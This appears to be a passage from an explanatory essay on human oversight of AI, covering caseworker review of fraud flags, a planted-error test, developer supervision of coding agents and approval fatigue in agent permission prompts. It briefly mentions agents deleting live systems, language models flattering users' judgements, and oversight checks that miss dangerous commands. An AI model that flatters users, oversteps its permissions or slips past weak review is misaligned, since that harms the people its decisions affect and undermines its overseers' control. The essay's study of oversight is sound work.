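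Sampling usually finds a fault too late to help the people whose cases reveal it, and people outside the sample may never learn that the same fault affected them. EDPS therefore recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high, covering different groups, and using the findings to change the system. Changing the system would help Anna only if the office also looked for everyone else whose employer had filed late.

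### What reviewers need

All six methods depend on conditions that an employer has to provide. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises four that Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024. Reviewers need the power to change what happens, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention and behaviour, and the right motives.

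Most interface designs try to meet the knowledge condition. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides it into three steps: the evidence has to be available, the reviewer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. A better screen won't help if Anna's payslips aren't in the file, but it might if they are on the ninth page, where the caseworker could miss them. If the caseworker sees them and wrongly concludes that Anna forged them, she needs better training or a way to check by phone.

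Overseers may have power only on paper. When Britain's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, about 40% of pupils received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but EDPS notes that the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The time overseers have affects both their knowledge and their self-control. In workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran, people had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 test answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every mark and found this ineffective and frustrating.

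Giving overseers the right motives may be the hardest part. EDPS describes a European Commission study in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from an AI. One version of the AI was designed to reduce bias and another wasn't. The professionals could reject discriminatory advice, but they were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair advice, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

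The frameworks differ over who counts as an overseer. EDPS focuses on people who can intervene before a decision takes effect. Gaube and colleagues also include two other groups: people who look for patterns across many decisions and can redesign the system, and compliance staff who can enforce the rules. At Anna's office, an analyst might notice that 30 bakery workers had received fraud flags in April, though no caseworker had seen more than two of those cases. The broader definition is more useful because it gives somebody the job of correcting the flagging rule.

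Researchers also disagree about whether approving every output counts as oversight. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) adopt a distinction between a person who must approve each output, who is part of the process that produces it, and an overseer, who stands outside that process and can correct it. On this view, routinely clicking "approve" is not oversight. Gaube and colleagues allow the same person to do both jobs. This needn't be a problem, since a doctor can use an AI diagnosis for her patient and also report that the tool keeps making the same mistake. The distinction is still a useful warning against measuring oversight by the number of approvals.

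### Three months of overseeing an AI tutor

Most studies of human review last an hour or two. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students could discuss exercises with an AI assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five of these conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

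The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One said that their job was to help students and that this task was time-consuming "for the wrong reasons". The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves, because nobody had set a common standard for how the assistant should behave.

In the ninth week the researchers made six changes, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing interesting ones and an update to the assistant based on the comments so far. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page, and seeing the assistant change made the work feel more worthwhile. But the researchers updated the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered.

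The study measured how the tutors felt about the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they caught, and eight tutors on one course can't represent all reviewers. Its finding about standards is still hard to dispute, because a screen can show two tutors that they disagree but can't decide what the assistant ought to do. Faas and colleagues argue that someone has to make that decision and take responsibility for it. Otherwise it falls to whichever tutor opens the conversation.

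### Relations between people

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on relations between people than on the link between one person and a machine. She gives most weight to relations among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. She worries that AI will weaken relations among professionals, because a confident score or a fluent answer gives them less reason to ask a colleague. She cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than humans did.

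These relations could have helped Anna. A colleague could have told the caseworker that small employers often file late, and a developer who heard about it could have fixed the rule. Anna could have explained the delay herself in a two-minute call. The tutors also seem to have wanted such contact, since they were sharing anonymised conversations privately before the researchers gave them a page for it.

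Banks offers a theory but doesn't test whether better relations help people catch more errors. Contact alone isn't enough, since Skitka's pairs did no better than people working alone. Relations probably help most when they bring in information that isn't on the screen, as a call to the claimant does. Oversight therefore needs both good relations and good interfaces, because a caseworker who would gladly call Anna still needs her telephone number and the time to call.

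### A test with 50 planted errors

A deployer can find out which of these problems it has. Suppose Anna's office takes 1,000 closed claims for which it knows the right answer. The fraud flag was right in 950 of them and wrong in 50. Late wage filings caused 25 of the wrong flags, and in the other 25 the software confused the claimant with someone of the same name. Over several weeks, the office mixes these claims into the normal queue, and caseworkers review them on the usual screen, with the usual minute per claim. The caseworkers know that the queue contains test cases but not which ones, and the office keeps test decisions from reaching claimants.

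The office then counts how many of the 50 wrong flags the caseworkers clear and how many of the 950 right flags they clear by mistake. It can't use these totals directly, because errors are more common in the test than in real work. Assume, as before, that 2% of real flags are wrong, that a wrongful suspension does $2,000 of harm and that a missed fraud costs $500. A minute of a caseworker's time costs $1. The table shows four possible results and what each would be worth per 1,000 real flags, compared with no review.

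| Wrong flags cleared, of 50 | Right flags cleared, of 950 | Net value per 1,000 real flags | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | +$28,400 | Keep the review |
| 25 (23 confused names, 2 late filings) | 19 | +$9,200 | Change the screen or the rule |
| 5 | 1 | +$2,500 | Change the time allowed and test again |
| 6 | 95 | −$45,200 | Drop the review |

With the first result, the caseworkers would save about 16 of every 20 honest claimants and let about five fraudsters go. The second result is also positive, so an office that looked only at the total might leave the process alone, even though the caseworkers are missing nearly all the late filings. Showing them the filing dates might fix this, and correcting the software certainly should.

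In the third case, the caseworkers approve almost everything. Their review just about pays for itself, but it misses nine errors in ten, so the office can't honestly call it a safeguard. The caseworkers may miss so many because they spend only a minute on each claim. If spending ten minutes matched the result in the first row, the review would cost $10,000 instead of $1,000 and would still be worth about $19,400.

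The caseworkers in the last row override the software often, but they clear 12% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones, so they can barely tell the two apart. More time or better information might help, and the office could first run another test with those changes. Until such a test succeeds, the office should stop this kind of review. It would then have to protect honest claimants in other ways, such as correcting the software and continuing payments until an appeal is settled.

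Testing caseworkers with 50 planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the share they catch. If they catch 40, the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. The office should set its thresholds before it sees the results, and repeat the test when the software or the staff change. Even a good result doesn't show how well caseworkers catch errors unlike the planted ones.

### How developers supervise agents

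The test assumes that a decision waits while someone reviews it. To finish one task, an AI agent may take hundreds of steps, such as opening files, running programs and sending messages, and most of these steps mean little on their own. Software developers have more experience with such agents than almost anyone else. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), who work at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom also worked there.

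The developers supervised agents in four ways. Before a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They then planned the task with the agent and broke the work into small pieces. They could watch the agent work and step in, but they rarely did, and some who tried to correct an agent halfway found it easier to stop and start again. Afterwards they reviewed the result. One developer approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

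Developers found it difficult to review the code afterwards because there was a lot of it and they hadn't written it. Each time an agent fixed one problem, they had to check everything again in case it had changed something else. Many therefore took shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed its tests. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe this as efficient rather than perfect oversight. These shortcuts can miss errors, because an agent can depart from a good plan and tests cover only the problems their author thought of.

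Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show a similar move away from approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

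Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring, and argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters rather than approve every action. That may be right, but experienced users could be interrupting less often per step if they give the agent longer tasks, because each turn would then contain more steps. The figures also don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments. On Anthropic's wider service, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

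### What people approve

Later figures make approving each step look much less effective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the company also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

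An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no real project to lose. The comparison also measures only how many dangerous commands were caught, not how many harmless ones were blocked. Even allowing for these weaknesses, the gap is so large that approving every step does not look like a good safeguard. In August Anthropic made the automated check the default on several of its plans. The developer Simon Willison agrees that people won't review actions safely if they have to click "OK" every few steps, but points out that the check still misses 11%. Anthropic itself advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

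Users behaved differently when the agent presented a plan, rejecting 39% of plans. They may often have wanted a different approach rather than found a mistake, but they were reading the plans. A plan comes up once and describes the whole task, so it gives a person more to think about than one of many requests to run a command.

### Every step, important steps or limits in advance

Suppose Anna's office replaces its software with an agent that reads claims, requests records, writes letters and proposes suspensions. It handles 200 claims a day, with 40 steps each. Approving all 8,000 steps at ten seconds each would take a person more than 22 hours. If only suspensions need approval and the agent proposes 20 a day, the person can spend 20 minutes on each and finish in under seven hours.

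| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | Nothing happens without a person's consent | People stop reading, and nobody can keep up |
| Approve important steps | People have time to think about each one | Someone has to know in advance which steps are important |
| Set limits in advance | Limits don't get tired, and work at any speed | They cover only what someone thought of |

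Requiring approval only for important steps is feasible because few steps can't be undone. Anthropic estimated in February that 0.8% of its agents' actions were irreversible. But an early step can matter more than it seems to. If the agent misreads the bakery's filing and writes "employer confirms undeclared earnings" in Anna's file, no one has to approve that note. Two weeks later, the person reviewing the suspension sees a tidy file with a clear reason. She has 20 minutes to review it, but she is relying on evidence the agent prepared. She should be able to open the original filing, and the office should require her to do so before stopping anyone's money.

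Limits can prevent some of this harm even if no one notices the mistake. The office could design the system so that the agent cannot stop payments until the claimant has a chance to reply, and so that it shuts down automatically if it proposes more than 30 suspensions in a day. Gaube and colleagues think that real-time supervision may be infeasible when many agents interact, and that such systems may need built-in limits before deployment.

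Limits are also a form of human oversight, which people set in advance. Those people find it as hard as anyone else to foresee harm, and several developers in the interviews felt they had little control over what an agent did. An office that uses all three methods in proportion would set firm limits first, have people approve suspensions, and afterwards review a random sample of complete claims, including the steps that seemed unimportant.

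### Whether a named owner is enough

If nobody can approve everything an agent does, an organisation could instead make one named person accountable for it. The argument is that people still make the decisions that matter. Medsker and Virmani (2026) point out in *The accountability vacuum* that when an agent deletes a company's live systems, people had defined its permissions and authorised its use. Calling the agent "autonomous" hides those choices. A named owner can't use that word to avoid responsibility, and she knows in advance that she will have to explain the permissions if something goes wrong. She doesn't need to watch every step, just as the head of a hospital doesn't watch every operation.

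The objection to naming one owner is that it can obscure responsibility just as much. Medsker and Virmani also argue that no single person controls everything that leads to an agent's failure, that agents act faster than people can intercept them, and that workers whose labour keeps "autonomous" systems running can be exposed to liability. An owner who didn't choose the agent, can't change its permissions and sees its log only after a complaint would be another moral crumple zone. She would have less control than Anna's caseworker, who could at least reject one flag.

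Whether a named owner is enough therefore depends on that person's job. If the office names its head of claims, who can refuse to deploy the agent, set its limits, pay for testing and switch it off, claimants can question someone who could have prevented the harm. She will need help from the developer, who should remain answerable for faults she could not have found. If the office instead names a junior caseworker and puts his name at the bottom of 200 letters a day, claimants will know whom to complain to, but he won't be able to change anything.
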